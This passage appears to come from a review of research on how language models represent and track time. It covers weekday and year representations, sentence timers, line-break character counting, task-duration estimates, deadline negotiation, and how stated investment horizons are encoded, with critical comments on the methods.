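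They also looked for uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The hidden states stayed near the angle of one of the two days, rather than between them, and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when one was certain.

Steering around the circle gave further evidence of separate states. At layer 2, equal steps had little effect near each weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the output changed in jumps. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed much more smoothly. This may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), who steered at a late layer, had earlier found gradual changes in behaviour.

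Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states than as a continuous ring. They acknowledge that sensitivity to steering is an uncertain guide, because researchers don't fully understand what causes these flat regions and the scores for the seven weekday words account for much of the pattern. The clock-time experiments don't depend on that measure and are more convincing. Weekdays are also a hard case for continuity, since language has no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday. The result doesn't show that years or durations are equally discrete, but a smooth curve drawn through years would need the same kind of test.

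### How far apart are two years?

A date probe shows whether years are in order but is less informative about their spacing. To study spacing, *The Other Mind* had the 12 models that rated the similarity of numbers also rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They used a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of a million ratings per model. The study subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then checked which of three formulas best predicted the distances.

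The first is the logarithmic distance between years *i* and *j*:

*d*_log = |log *i* − log *j*|

The second, *d*_lev, is the edit distance between the two strings of digits. The third measures each year from a reference year *R*, which the study fixed at 2025:

*d*_ref = |log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*||

This version applies when both years are on the same side of *R*. When they are on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead of subtracted. The formula assumes that years are harder to tell apart the further they are from the present, in either direction. The table shows how much the three distances differ for the same pairs of years, using natural logarithms.

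| Pair | Years apart | Logarithmic | Edit | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1625 and 1635 | 10 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2005 and 2015 | 10 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1999 and 2000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1600 and 1900 | 300 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 20 | 0.010 | 1 | 4.61 |

Edit distance controls for how the years are written. A model that compared only digits would rate 1600 and 1900 as closer than 1999 and 2000, because the first pair differs in one digit and the second in all four. A model with a scale of time would rate 1999 and 2000 as closer. If edit distance predicts a model's ratings as well as the other formulas do, the ratings are poor evidence of a scale.

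The control is imperfect because years close in time usually share digits too. The study also fitted each formula separately, so the results do not show how much the calendar explains beyond spelling.

Distance from 2025 predicted the ratings best in six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Its *R*² was highest in Qwen2.5 14B, at 0.63, compared with 0.54 for logarithmic distance and 0.47 for edit distance. Edit distance was a slightly better predictor in Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. Logarithmic distance was best in Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smallest Qwen model. None of the formulas predicted the ratings in the two smallest Llama models.

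When the prompt labeled the same values as numbers, logarithmic distance was the best predictor in nine of the 12 models. In GPT-4o, distance from 2025 was the best predictor for numbers as well. GPT-4o may treat any four-digit number in this range as a year.

These results support Weber's law less strongly than they might seem to, because the largest year in the test is only 1.66 times the smallest. Over so narrow a range, logarithmic distance is almost proportional to the number of years between two dates. The evidence for compression comes from the reference formula, which the study tried only with 2025 as the reference year. A separate analysis looked for the region where models rate neighbouring years as least similar. It placed the reference year at 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o, but found no clear reference year for several other models.

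The study also compared how neurons in the ten open models responded to the same digits after "Year:" and after "Number:". Typically, between 0.67% and 1.71% of feed-forward neurons responded much more strongly to years. In the larger models, the average activity of the most selective neurons was lowest near a particular year and rose with distance in either direction. In one layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in this activity for past years.

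Linear probes trained on about 500,000 pairs then tried to recover each of the three distances from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model families differed:

- In the smaller Llama models, logarithmic distance was the easiest to recover. In the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, distance from 2025 became easier to recover in later layers, until the two were about equal.
- In the Qwen models, logarithmic distance appeared in the early layers and distance from 2025 in the middle ones. Towards the end, distance from 2025 reached its peak while logarithmic distance became much harder to recover.
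- In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, edit distance also became prominent in later layers.

The study interprets this as a progression from plain numbers to a sense of time centred on the present. The late-layer results may have a simpler explanation. The model prepares its similarity rating at the last token, so a probe there may be detecting the rating itself. In models whose ratings follow distance from 2025, the probe would then easily recover that distance, whether or not the model represents individual years relative to the present. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing the model's internal state for one of the two years and checking whether the rating changes as the formula predicts.

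The pattern might also come from how people write about years, because two of the three text-embedding models in the study showed a similar structure.

### Straighter year lines and better answers

If models use an internal line of years to calculate with dates, those with a more orderly line should calculate better. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026) tests for this relationship across languages. Its 15,000 questions cover date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They consist of 750 English questions and their translations into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, with dates written in four ways for each language.

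For each year from 1990 to 2024, the study averages a model's hidden states over several contexts, then fits a linear probe to predict the year from these averages. It calls the probe's *R*² "temporal linearity". A probe with thousands of weights can fit 35 years perfectly, as it can Cacioli's 26 numbers, so *R*² is informative only when computed on years left out of the fit.

Models with higher overall linearity tended to answer more questions correctly in English (*r* = 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and close to zero in Hausa (0.10).

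Tokenisation mattered more in Arabic and Hausa, which have less training text. A fragmentation score measures how badly a tokeniser breaks up a date by counting split numbers, lost separators and extra tokens. For example, Gemma 3 splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three pieces but keeps the German "Oktober" whole. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In a regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models, linearity was the stronger predictor in English, German and Chinese, and fragmentation was the stronger predictor in Arabic and Hausa.

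Accuracy was usually most strongly related to the linearity of years, while its relationship with the linearity of months and days was weaker and less consistent. The study suggests that most calculations rely on the order of years, while months and days depend more on the words and punctuation of each language. The measure itself may also contribute, because a model that represented months or days accurately as a circle would score poorly for linearity. If a model arranged the 12 months in a perfect circle and had no other information about them, the best possible linear probe for the month's number would have an *R*² of only 0.63, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce the drop from 12 back to 1. For the 31 days of a month, the maximum would be 0.61.

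The study describes its analysis as correlational, so it can show that orderly internal representations of years and correct answers tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. Training on more and better text would probably improve both, even if the models never used the line of years to answer. The regression gives each model its own baseline, which removes differences in overall ability between models. But a model may still have seen far more English than Hausa and so be better at everything in English. Models from the same family are also not independent evidence.

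The accuracy scores also have problems. Six of the 14 models in the study's main comparison scored below 10% in Hausa, which leaves little variation for any measure to explain. Qwen3 14B averaged 16.8% across the five languages, while the much smaller Qwen3 4B averaged 41.5%. The models had to answer without examples or written reasoning, so some may have failed because of the answer format rather than the dates.

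Looking at errors within a single model would avoid most of these problems. If the model calculates with its line of years, it should make more mistakes about years that are misplaced on the line, and moving those years to their correct positions should reduce the mistakes.

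## Do language models keep track of elapsed time?

A language model has no clock. If a user writes on Monday and again on Thursday, the model receives the second message directly after the first, and nothing marks the three days between them unless someone adds a date. It also cannot observe how long its own writing takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The prompt does not show which applies.

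Because the model has the text, however, it can work out how many tokens or sentences have passed since some event in it. Converting that distance into clock time requires knowing how fast the text was written.

### Two timers in one document

Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested whether models keep two such counts at once. They built 100 documents of 48 short sentences each, using simple statements about a house or a field. As well as switching language every three sentences, the documents change topic every four, from starting points that vary independently. The number of sentences since the last switch therefore gives no clue to the number since the last topic change. Part of one document runs as follows:

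| Sentence | Topic | Sentences since language switch | Sentences since topic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der Fluss ist breit. | field | 0 | 1 |
| Der Stein ist grau. | field | 1 | 2 |
| Der Wald ist dunkel. | field | 2 | 3 |
| The chair is heavy. | house | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is bright. | house | 1 | 1 |
| The window is open. | house | 2 | 2 |

Zhang and Marin-Llobet call each count a timer. They recorded the hidden state at the end of every sentence, in the middle layer of ten open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to recover both timers. They first subtracted each document's average and any trend with position, so that the probes could not rely on a sentence's position in the document. When testing the topic timer, they left out sentences where it was 3. Each timer then had three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probes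 were right 84% to 96% of the time for language and 40% to 53% for topic, depending on the model.

A probe could beat chance just by detecting the switch. When the researchers left out the sentences where a switch had just happened, the probes could still tell whether it was one or two sentences ago, with 89.3% accuracy for language and 59.8% for topic, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is probably lower for topic because a move from houses to fields is less obvious than a move from English to German.

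The researchers next tested whether the two timers occupy separate parts of the hidden state. For each timer, they averaged the hidden states at each of its three values. The three averages define a plane, which they removed from the hidden states before training a new probe on what was left. The table gives the average accuracy across the ten models.

| Timer | Hidden state intact | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
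|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing a timer's own plane eliminated 84% of the above-chance signal for language and 57% for topic, while removing the other timer's plane made little difference. However, the planes are only partly independent. Their average angle is 54°, compared with about 80° for unrelated planes, and a probe confined to the topic plane can still recover some of the language timer.

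Some of this overlap may come from a general code for how recently something happened. In four of the models, Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested six kinds of event, including changes of language, speaker label and punctuation. A single plane fitted to all six recovered 78.5% of the signal that separate planes for each kind recovered. Position in this shared plane reflects how many sentences have passed since an event, largely regardless of what the event was, so it has some of the independence from wording that an internal scale requires.

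Three values are too few to show whether a timer forms a scale, so the researchers extended the range in steps until each timer had 51 values, from 0 to 50 sentences. Across four models, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. The number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation among the averages rose from about two to about four. A model with an unrelated feature for each count would need many more, so nearby counts probably have similar hidden states. The timers also became slightly less separate. Removing one timer's subspace reduced the other's correlation by 4.9% with 51 values, compared with 0.15% with three.

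The models also respond to the schedule. Two sentences after a switch, a document that switches languages every three sentences is due for another switch, while one that switches every four is not. Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared the probabilities each model gave to the next statement in the other language and in the current one. All ten models favoured a switch more strongly when one was due. After the researchers corrected for differences between the schedules that were already present one sentence earlier, the odds of a switch were between 6 and 63 times as high when one was due.

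The researchers then tested whether the timer state causes this behaviour. They shifted the hidden state at the end of a sentence from the average for one timer value to the average for another. A probe then decoded the new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% after a random shift of the same size. But shifting the language timer from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect on the text predicted next. The difference between its effect on the log odds of a switch and that of an equally large shift in the topic timer ranged from −0.033 to +0.029. The language shift had the larger effect in five of the ten models, as expected by chance.

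This null result covers one type of change, made at one token in one layer. Later layers can still draw on the earlier sentences, so a model might recompute the schedule after the intervention. Whether a timer value of 2 makes a switch likely also depends on the length of the schedule, which the researchers did not change. The experiment is good evidence that models represent distance from an event, but it does not show that they use this particular representation to predict the next sentence.

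### Counting characters to the end of a line

Researchers have better evidence that language models use a count of characters. Emails, court rulings and source code often have line breaks at a fixed width, and a model trained on them learns to predict the breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, does this.

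In their main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the word would fit. The input doesn't state the length of any word or line, so the model has to calculate them:

1. The embedding of each token contains information about how many characters the token has.
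2. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each head multiplies a number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of their outputs is more accurate than any one of them.
3. At each line break, the model stores a similar count for the line that has just ended, which indicates the line width.
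4. Other attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the current count with the line width to estimate how many characters are left.
5. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variation in six dimensions. A linear probe still recovers the count with an *R*² of 0.985. Each of the model's features for character count covers a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The count is therefore less precise on longer lines, much as Weber's law would suggest.

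The curve matters for the comparison in step 4. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching components and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, this would give their product, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. If they were points on a circle, it would give the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the points coincide. A boundary head, in effect, rotates one curve relative to the other so that the best match comes when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

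Three interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but not other tokens. When they replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum example with other values, the probability of a line break changed accordingly. They also inserted "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes, without changing the line's length. Some of the counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly.

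The substitution by Gurnee and colleagues worked where Zhang and Marin-Llobet's did not, perhaps partly because it was more thorough. It changed the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers and kept the two counts consistent with each other. Another possible reason is that line breaking requires a precise count, while a model might predict a change of language by recognising a repeated pattern.

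A line typed in ten seconds can have the same character count as a line composed over a week, so character count does not measure duration. But the mechanism shows that a model can build and use a scale for a quantity that no word in the text expresses.

### Counting down to a target length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always produced the right length for targets below 11 words, and its median error for 24-word targets was less than four words.

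To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts that asked for sentences of different lengths. They let the model write most of a short sentence under the longer target, then replaced the hidden state at the token "-word" with the one from the shorter-target prompt. This made the model much more likely to write the final word early. The effect disappeared after layer 18, where three attention heads read the target length. The heads' combined output rises smoothly as the sentence nears its end, whatever the target length.

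The model can also infer a target length from the prompt. If a prompt contains two random strings of 40 characters, the model predicts that a third will also have 40. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as when the prompt contained the shorter strings.

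They also compared how the model represents lengths in different units, using words, characters in random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one unit, they looked for the length in another unit with the most similar internal state. The matches fell close to a straight line, with *r*² between 0.93 and 0.97, as if the model applied a fixed conversion rate. This is closer to a common scale than what Cacioli found for durations, where changing the unit moved the hidden state further than changing the duration did. However, the similarity does not show that the model can convert accurately between units.

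The researchers searched web text and chat logs and found other places where the output of these heads signals an approaching end, including tweets, haikus and the cells of text tables. They selected these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples are weaker evidence than the experiments on sentences and strings. In every case the quantity is the amount of text left before a target, which the model could represent without representing minutes or days.

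### The order of passages in a novel

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, tested memory for order over a whole book, a much longer distance than a line or a short sentence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, without chapter numbers or dates, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage came first. They put the same kind of question to 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days.

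People and models were close to chance at ordering passages that were near each other, and did better as the distance grew. Both models reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The models could have worked out the order from the plot, so Pink and colleagues shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the models mainly rely on where a passage appeared in the text.

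The researchers then looked for attention heads whose output follows the order of the passages. They found a direction for each head using a list of 60,000 random nouns, then tested it on the shuffled novels and a parliamentary transcript. One head stood out in each model. When the question repeats a passage, this head retrieves information the model stored when it first processed that passage. The value of the head's output along a single direction indicates how early or late the passage came. Removing that direction from the output while the model processed the two passages reduced accuracy by 10% to 15%, to near chance. In the 8B model, strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%.

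The models therefore use this code, but the evidence that it forms a scale covers only order. Pink and colleagues measured how well each head ranked the passages, not whether equal distances in the text produced equal distances along the direction. The ranking was also based on the order of the passages in the text, not the order of the events they describe. If a chapter described events from twenty years earlier, its passages would still count as later than those of the previous chapter.

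### Progress through a diffusion model's answer

Diffusion language models do not write from left to right. They start with an answer made up entirely of masked tokens, which act as blanks, and fill in some of them at each step. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, which receive no explicit signal of how far the process has gone. They defined progress as

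τ = 1 − *M*/*L*

where *M* is the number of tokens still masked and *L* is the length of the answer. Halfway through, τ is 0.5.

Small neural networks trained as probes recovered τ from the hidden state of a single token, with an *R*² above 0.5 at every layer of LLaDA. The researchers then averaged the hidden states at each of 100 levels of progress and steered the models by replacing the average for the current level with the average for another. In late layers, steering towards the end of the process raised the models' confidence in their predictions, and steering towards the start lowered it. Random changes of the same size had no such consistent effect.

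Steering in early layers did little, because later layers corrected most of the change. A similar correction could have hidden an effect in Zhang and Marin-Llobet's experiment, although they studied a different kind of model.

Despite its name, diffusion time (τ) is a proportion of text. A half-finished answer has the same τ whether it has taken one second or one minute, and the model can estimate τ from the remaining blanks.

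### Estimating how long a task takes

None of these internal counts gives a model access to clock time. Researchers have studied how well models track clock time mostly by testing their behaviour. The models they tested were released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take to complete each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, and then timed them. He also asked them which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 pairs chosen to be difficult. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled as harder was quicker.

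| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on all 26 pairs | Correct on the 11 misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 58% | 55% |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 46% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o estimated durations that would suit a person, often minutes for tasks that took the models seconds. Their estimates weren't much better after they had done the task, when GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In six longer tasks with tool use, the advance estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10, and GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes.

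Garikaparthi concludes from the misleading pairs that GPT-5 judges time by how hard a task sounds. That is plausible, but GPT-5 was tested on only 11 of these pairs and got 2 right. A model that guessed would do this badly about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed independently, at least one would do this badly about one time in eight. The tasks in each pair also took very similar amounts of time, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds in one pair. Accuracy was nearly perfect on randomly chosen pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Models can evidently tell long tasks from short ones when the difference is large, perhaps because they can predict roughly how much text each requires, but they lack the information to convert that into seconds.

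### Negotiating against a deadline

A model that cannot measure time might still behave sensibly if someone tells it the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, including salary and holidays, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, and the prompt explained this rule. The models learned the total time at the start, and in one of the two conditions every message also stated how many seconds were left.

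With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, the pair reached a deal in 4% of negotiations (12 of 300) when they were told the limit once, and in 32% (97 of 300) when they received updates. The offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the models accepted them more often with updates.

When the limit was set in turns instead of time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, even with only five turns. It had about seven turns on average under the time limits, so a shortage of turns doesn't explain the failures.

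Knowing the number of seconds left may not be the main benefit of the updates. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a repeated reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the model should act urgently. The reminder led to more deals than the countdown, although it contained no information about the time. They also tried repeating the total limit at every turn and, in a separate batch, instructing the models to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, including the comparison conditions run alongside each batch.

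| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch: limit stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| First batch: limit repeated every turn | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| First batch: time left stated every turn | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Second batch: limit stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Second batch: model told to track time | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Second batch: time left stated every turn | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

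Repeating the limit helped two of the models slightly. Telling the models to track time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 less, and did not help GPT-5-mini. The improvement is possible because this test partly converts clock time into text length. At 150 words per minute, a typical message of 93 words uses about 37 seconds, so a model can estimate the elapsed time by counting words. GPT-5.1-chat-latest seems to have had much of the information it needed but rarely used it without being told to.

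The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten models and settings. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, reached a deal about 31% of the time with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached one, so its results provide little evidence about whether it tracks time. The researchers did not test people, who might also have run out of time if they heard the limit only once.

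### Deciding whether information is out of date

Many AI systems can call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. If a user asks for a share price and asks again an hour later, the system should look it up again, but it can reuse an earlier answer about the radius of the Earth.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, created 1,864 conversations of this kind across 76 scenarios. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly favoured calling a tool or clearly favoured answering directly. They scored 18 models by averaging the share of correct decisions in these two groups, so a model that guessed, or always called a tool, would score 50%.

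Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. This is expected, since the three versions of a conversation look identical without them. With a timestamp on every message, some of the larger models improved, but none scored above 65%. For most models, timestamps increased the number of tool calls both when people wanted one and when they did not. Stating the length of the gap directly, so that the model didn't have to subtract one time from another, helped little. Models therefore seem to have less trouble calculating the interval than judging what it means for the information they have.

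Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign that information is old. If so, the models are substituting distance in the text for clock time, which fails when a user asks ten questions in a minute or two questions a week apart. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp, which also supports this interpretation.

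A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. More detailed instructions, with examples of when to call a tool after a given interval, substantially improved OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Training was more effective. Cheng and colleagues trained several open models of up to 8 billion parameters on people's preferences in some of the scenarios, and all of them improved greatly on the remaining scenarios. Even small models can evidently learn to act on timestamps, but the experiment doesn't show whether they learned a scale of elapsed time or a set of rules for particular kinds of information.

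## How is a stated time horizon, from seconds to centuries, laid out inside a model?

When a prompt states a time horizon, the model doesn't need to keep track of time, but it still has to represent how far away "8 months" or "2 centuries" is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave one model thousands of versions of an investment problem, with horizons from one second to five centuries, and found that its hidden states are ordered from short horizons to long ones. They also describe how this arrangement changes as the model prepares to answer, but parts of that description depend on how they drew their plots.

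### The investment problem

The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has about 4 billion parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. It answers without writing out its reasoning first, so no text of variable length separates the prompt from the answer. This makes it easier to compare the same token across prompts. The researchers also chose it because small differences in wording rarely changed its choices, and because most of their experiments could run on a laptop.

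Every prompt uses the same labelled fields. Here is one of them in shortened form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Plan for the household's future. |
| Task | As head of the household, choose the best investment: a) $20,000 in 6 months, or b) $500,000 in 10 years. |
| Objective | Think deeply about which is preferable. |
| Constraint | Select the option with the greatest benefit for this time horizon: 8 months. |
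| Action | Select one option and explain the choice. |
| Format | "I choose: a) or b). My reasoning: …" |

The constraint field states the horizon. The researchers' published configuration for the geometry experiment lists 17 settings for this field: no horizon, 1 second, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week, 1, 2 and 6 months, 1, 3 and 5 years, 1, 3 and 5 decades, and 1, 2 and 5 centuries. The rewards range from $1,000 to $100,000. The short-term option has a delay of one day to 20 years, and the long-term option has a delay of one to 100 years. Combining these values produced 4,588 prompts.

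In a small fraction of prompts, the "short-term" option may pay out no sooner than the "long-term" one, because the two ranges of delays overlap. Rios-Sialer and colleagues noticed no systematic effect of this overlap, but it adds some noise to any comparison between short-term and long-term choices.

### Finding the main directions of variation

The researchers recorded the model's internal states at 15 layers and 16 kinds of position in the text. The positions include the tokens at and just after the horizon, the last token of several fields, the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and two tokens in the reply. At each layer they saved the residual stream at three points, and the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward block. This gave up to 15 × 5 × 16 = 1,200 combinations of layer, component and position, and they ran a principal component analysis on each.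 This method uses no labels, so the researchers could not have imposed an order on the horizons.

The researchers report that the first component accounts for 44% to 71% of the variation at key positions. That range comes from four combinations:

| Layer | Component | Token | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Residual stream | End of the user's message | 43.8% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
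| 24 | Attention output | End of the user's message | 45.6% | 29.1% | 8.3% |
| 24 | Residual stream | "assistant", just before the reply | 49.0% | 28.7% | 10.3% |
| 31 | Residual stream | "assistant", just before the reply | 70.7% | 16.3% | 7.3% |

These percentages measure how much of the total variation lies along one direction, and the variation along that direction need not all be due to the horizon. The prompts also differ in their rewards and delays, and some have no constraint field. These differences can contribute to the first component, as can the model's choice between the two options.

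Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret the rise from 44% to 71% as a sign that the temporal signal consolidates. But most of the rise occurs between layers 24 and 31 at the word "assistant", where they also report that the first component separates short-term from long-term choices. The growing share may therefore reflect the model's choice more than the stated horizon. They could test this by calculating how much variation along this component remains among prompts with the same horizon.

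### An ordered fan

The main plots show each prompt's score on the first component from layer to layer, coloured by horizon. The lines start close together and spread apart in later layers, with short horizons on one side and long horizons on the other. The researchers found this order at four positions: just after the horizon, at the end of the action field, at the end of the format field, and at the line break just before the reply. The scores reach about 100 or more on either side of zero.

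Some of this widening would happen whatever the states represented. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, so the differences between them tend to grow. The order is therefore more informative than the width. The researchers also plotted the hidden states from just after the stated horizon on two components at layers 3, 18 and 24, and found that the groups of horizons became easier to tell apart in the middle and upper layers.

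The fan persists well beyond the constraint field. The hidden states are still in order of horizon at the end of the format field, after instructions about how to answer that are the same in every prompt. The current token is also the same in every prompt, so the model must have carried the information forward from the constraint field. This order doesn't show whether the model carries the length of the horizon or only the identity of a unit word such as "decades".

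At the end of the user's message, the states for prompts without a horizon lie apart from the fan, but they move into line with it by the word "assistant". The initial separation may have little to do with time, because these prompts lack the entire constraint field (24 tokens in one closely examined pair) and so differ from the others in length and wording. If their later position is near the states for a particular horizon, the model might assume that horizon by default, but the published analysis does not identify such a horizon.

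### What a change of sign means

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the direction of the fan flips within the prompt. Short horizons have strongly negative scores on the first component at the end of the action field and positive scores at the end of the format field. They conclude that the horizon information is present throughout, but that the model does not yet encode it in a stable way.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, however. If *v* is the direction of the first component, a hidden state *h* has the score

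*s* = *v* · (*h* − *h̄*)

where *h̄* is the average hidden state. Replacing *v* with −*v* changes every score from *s* to −*s*. Both directions account for exactly the same amount of variation, so principal component analysis gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose that the states for one month, one year and one decade score −60, 0 and 60. With the opposite sign they score 60, 0 and −60, but the hidden states, their order and the distances between them are all unchanged.

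According to the methods appendix, the researchers fitted the components for these plots separately for each layer, model component and position. They then matched the signs of neighbouring layers or positions by correlation, so that prompts with high scores at one tend to have high scores at the next. This makes the fan continuous from layer to layer in a plot that follows one position, but it does not connect the signs in the separate plots for the action and format fields. The reported flip between those fields could therefore be an accident of two separate calculations.

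Another plot follows layer 24 from token to token, matching the signs of the scores at neighbouring positions. This removes simple sign flips where the scores at two positions are strongly correlated. Where they are barely correlated, the choice of sign is nearly random, and it affects all the positions that follow. The researchers describe wild oscillations early in the prompt, but some of these cannot reflect the horizon. The two investment options come before the constraint field, so the hidden states there contain no information about the horizon.

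The direction may still change between positions, but showing this requires a direction whose sign has a meaning. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* offers a suitable method in its analysis of calendar years. It subtracts the average hidden state for each year from the average for the following year, so every step points forward in time. If most of the steps point the same way, the model has a stable forward direction. The same idea would work for horizons:

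*d*ₚ = *h̄*ₚ(1 decade) − *h̄*ₚ(1 month)

Here *h̄*ₚ is the average hidden state for a given horizon at position *p*, and *d*ₚ always points from the shorter horizon to the longer one. The cosine of the angle between the *d*ₚ of two positions would show whether the direction truly reverses. A value near 1 would mean that the direction is the same at both positions, near 0 that the two directions are unrelated, and near −1 that the direction is reversed. A reversal would matter for steering, because a vector that lengthens the horizon at one token would shorten it at another.

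### Does the direction settle at the end of the user's message?

The user's message is followed by a marker that ends it, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant", and another line break before the model's reply. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the fan becomes stable at the end-of-message marker, with short horizons on the negative side and long ones on the positive side.

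The evidence is mixed on whether the model has a consistent main direction across layers. The researchers compared the first components at different layers by the angles between them, which is more informative than comparing signs. At the end of the user's message, the directions are similar in neighbouring layers but differ substantially between layers 0 to 12 and layers 18 and above. In the middle and later layers, the residual stream, attention output and feed-forward output also share similar directions, so the model seems to have a consistent main direction in those layers.

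This comparison covers different layers at one place in the text, so it does not show that the direction is steadier there than earlier in the prompt, or that it stays the same afterwards. The researchers report sign changes at four positions, and one of these, the line break after "assistant", comes after the supposed point of stability. They also report that the direction has not fully settled at the word "choose" or at the letter of the chosen option. Since the signs are arbitrary, neither the earlier nor the later sign changes prove that the direction is unstable.

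### From a horizon to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that attention turns the horizon into a binary preference over the four tokens that follow the user's message. They compare plots coloured by horizon with plots of the same states coloured by the option that the model eventually chose:

1. At the marker that ends the message, the states are in order of horizon, but those that lead to short-term and long-term choices overlap heavily.
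2. At the line break, the attention output shows a weak separation between the two choices. Its scores trace a V shape through the middle layers instead of a smooth fan.
3. At the marker that opens the new turn, the separation is stronger.
4. At "assistant", the two choices form separate bands in both the attention output and the residual stream.

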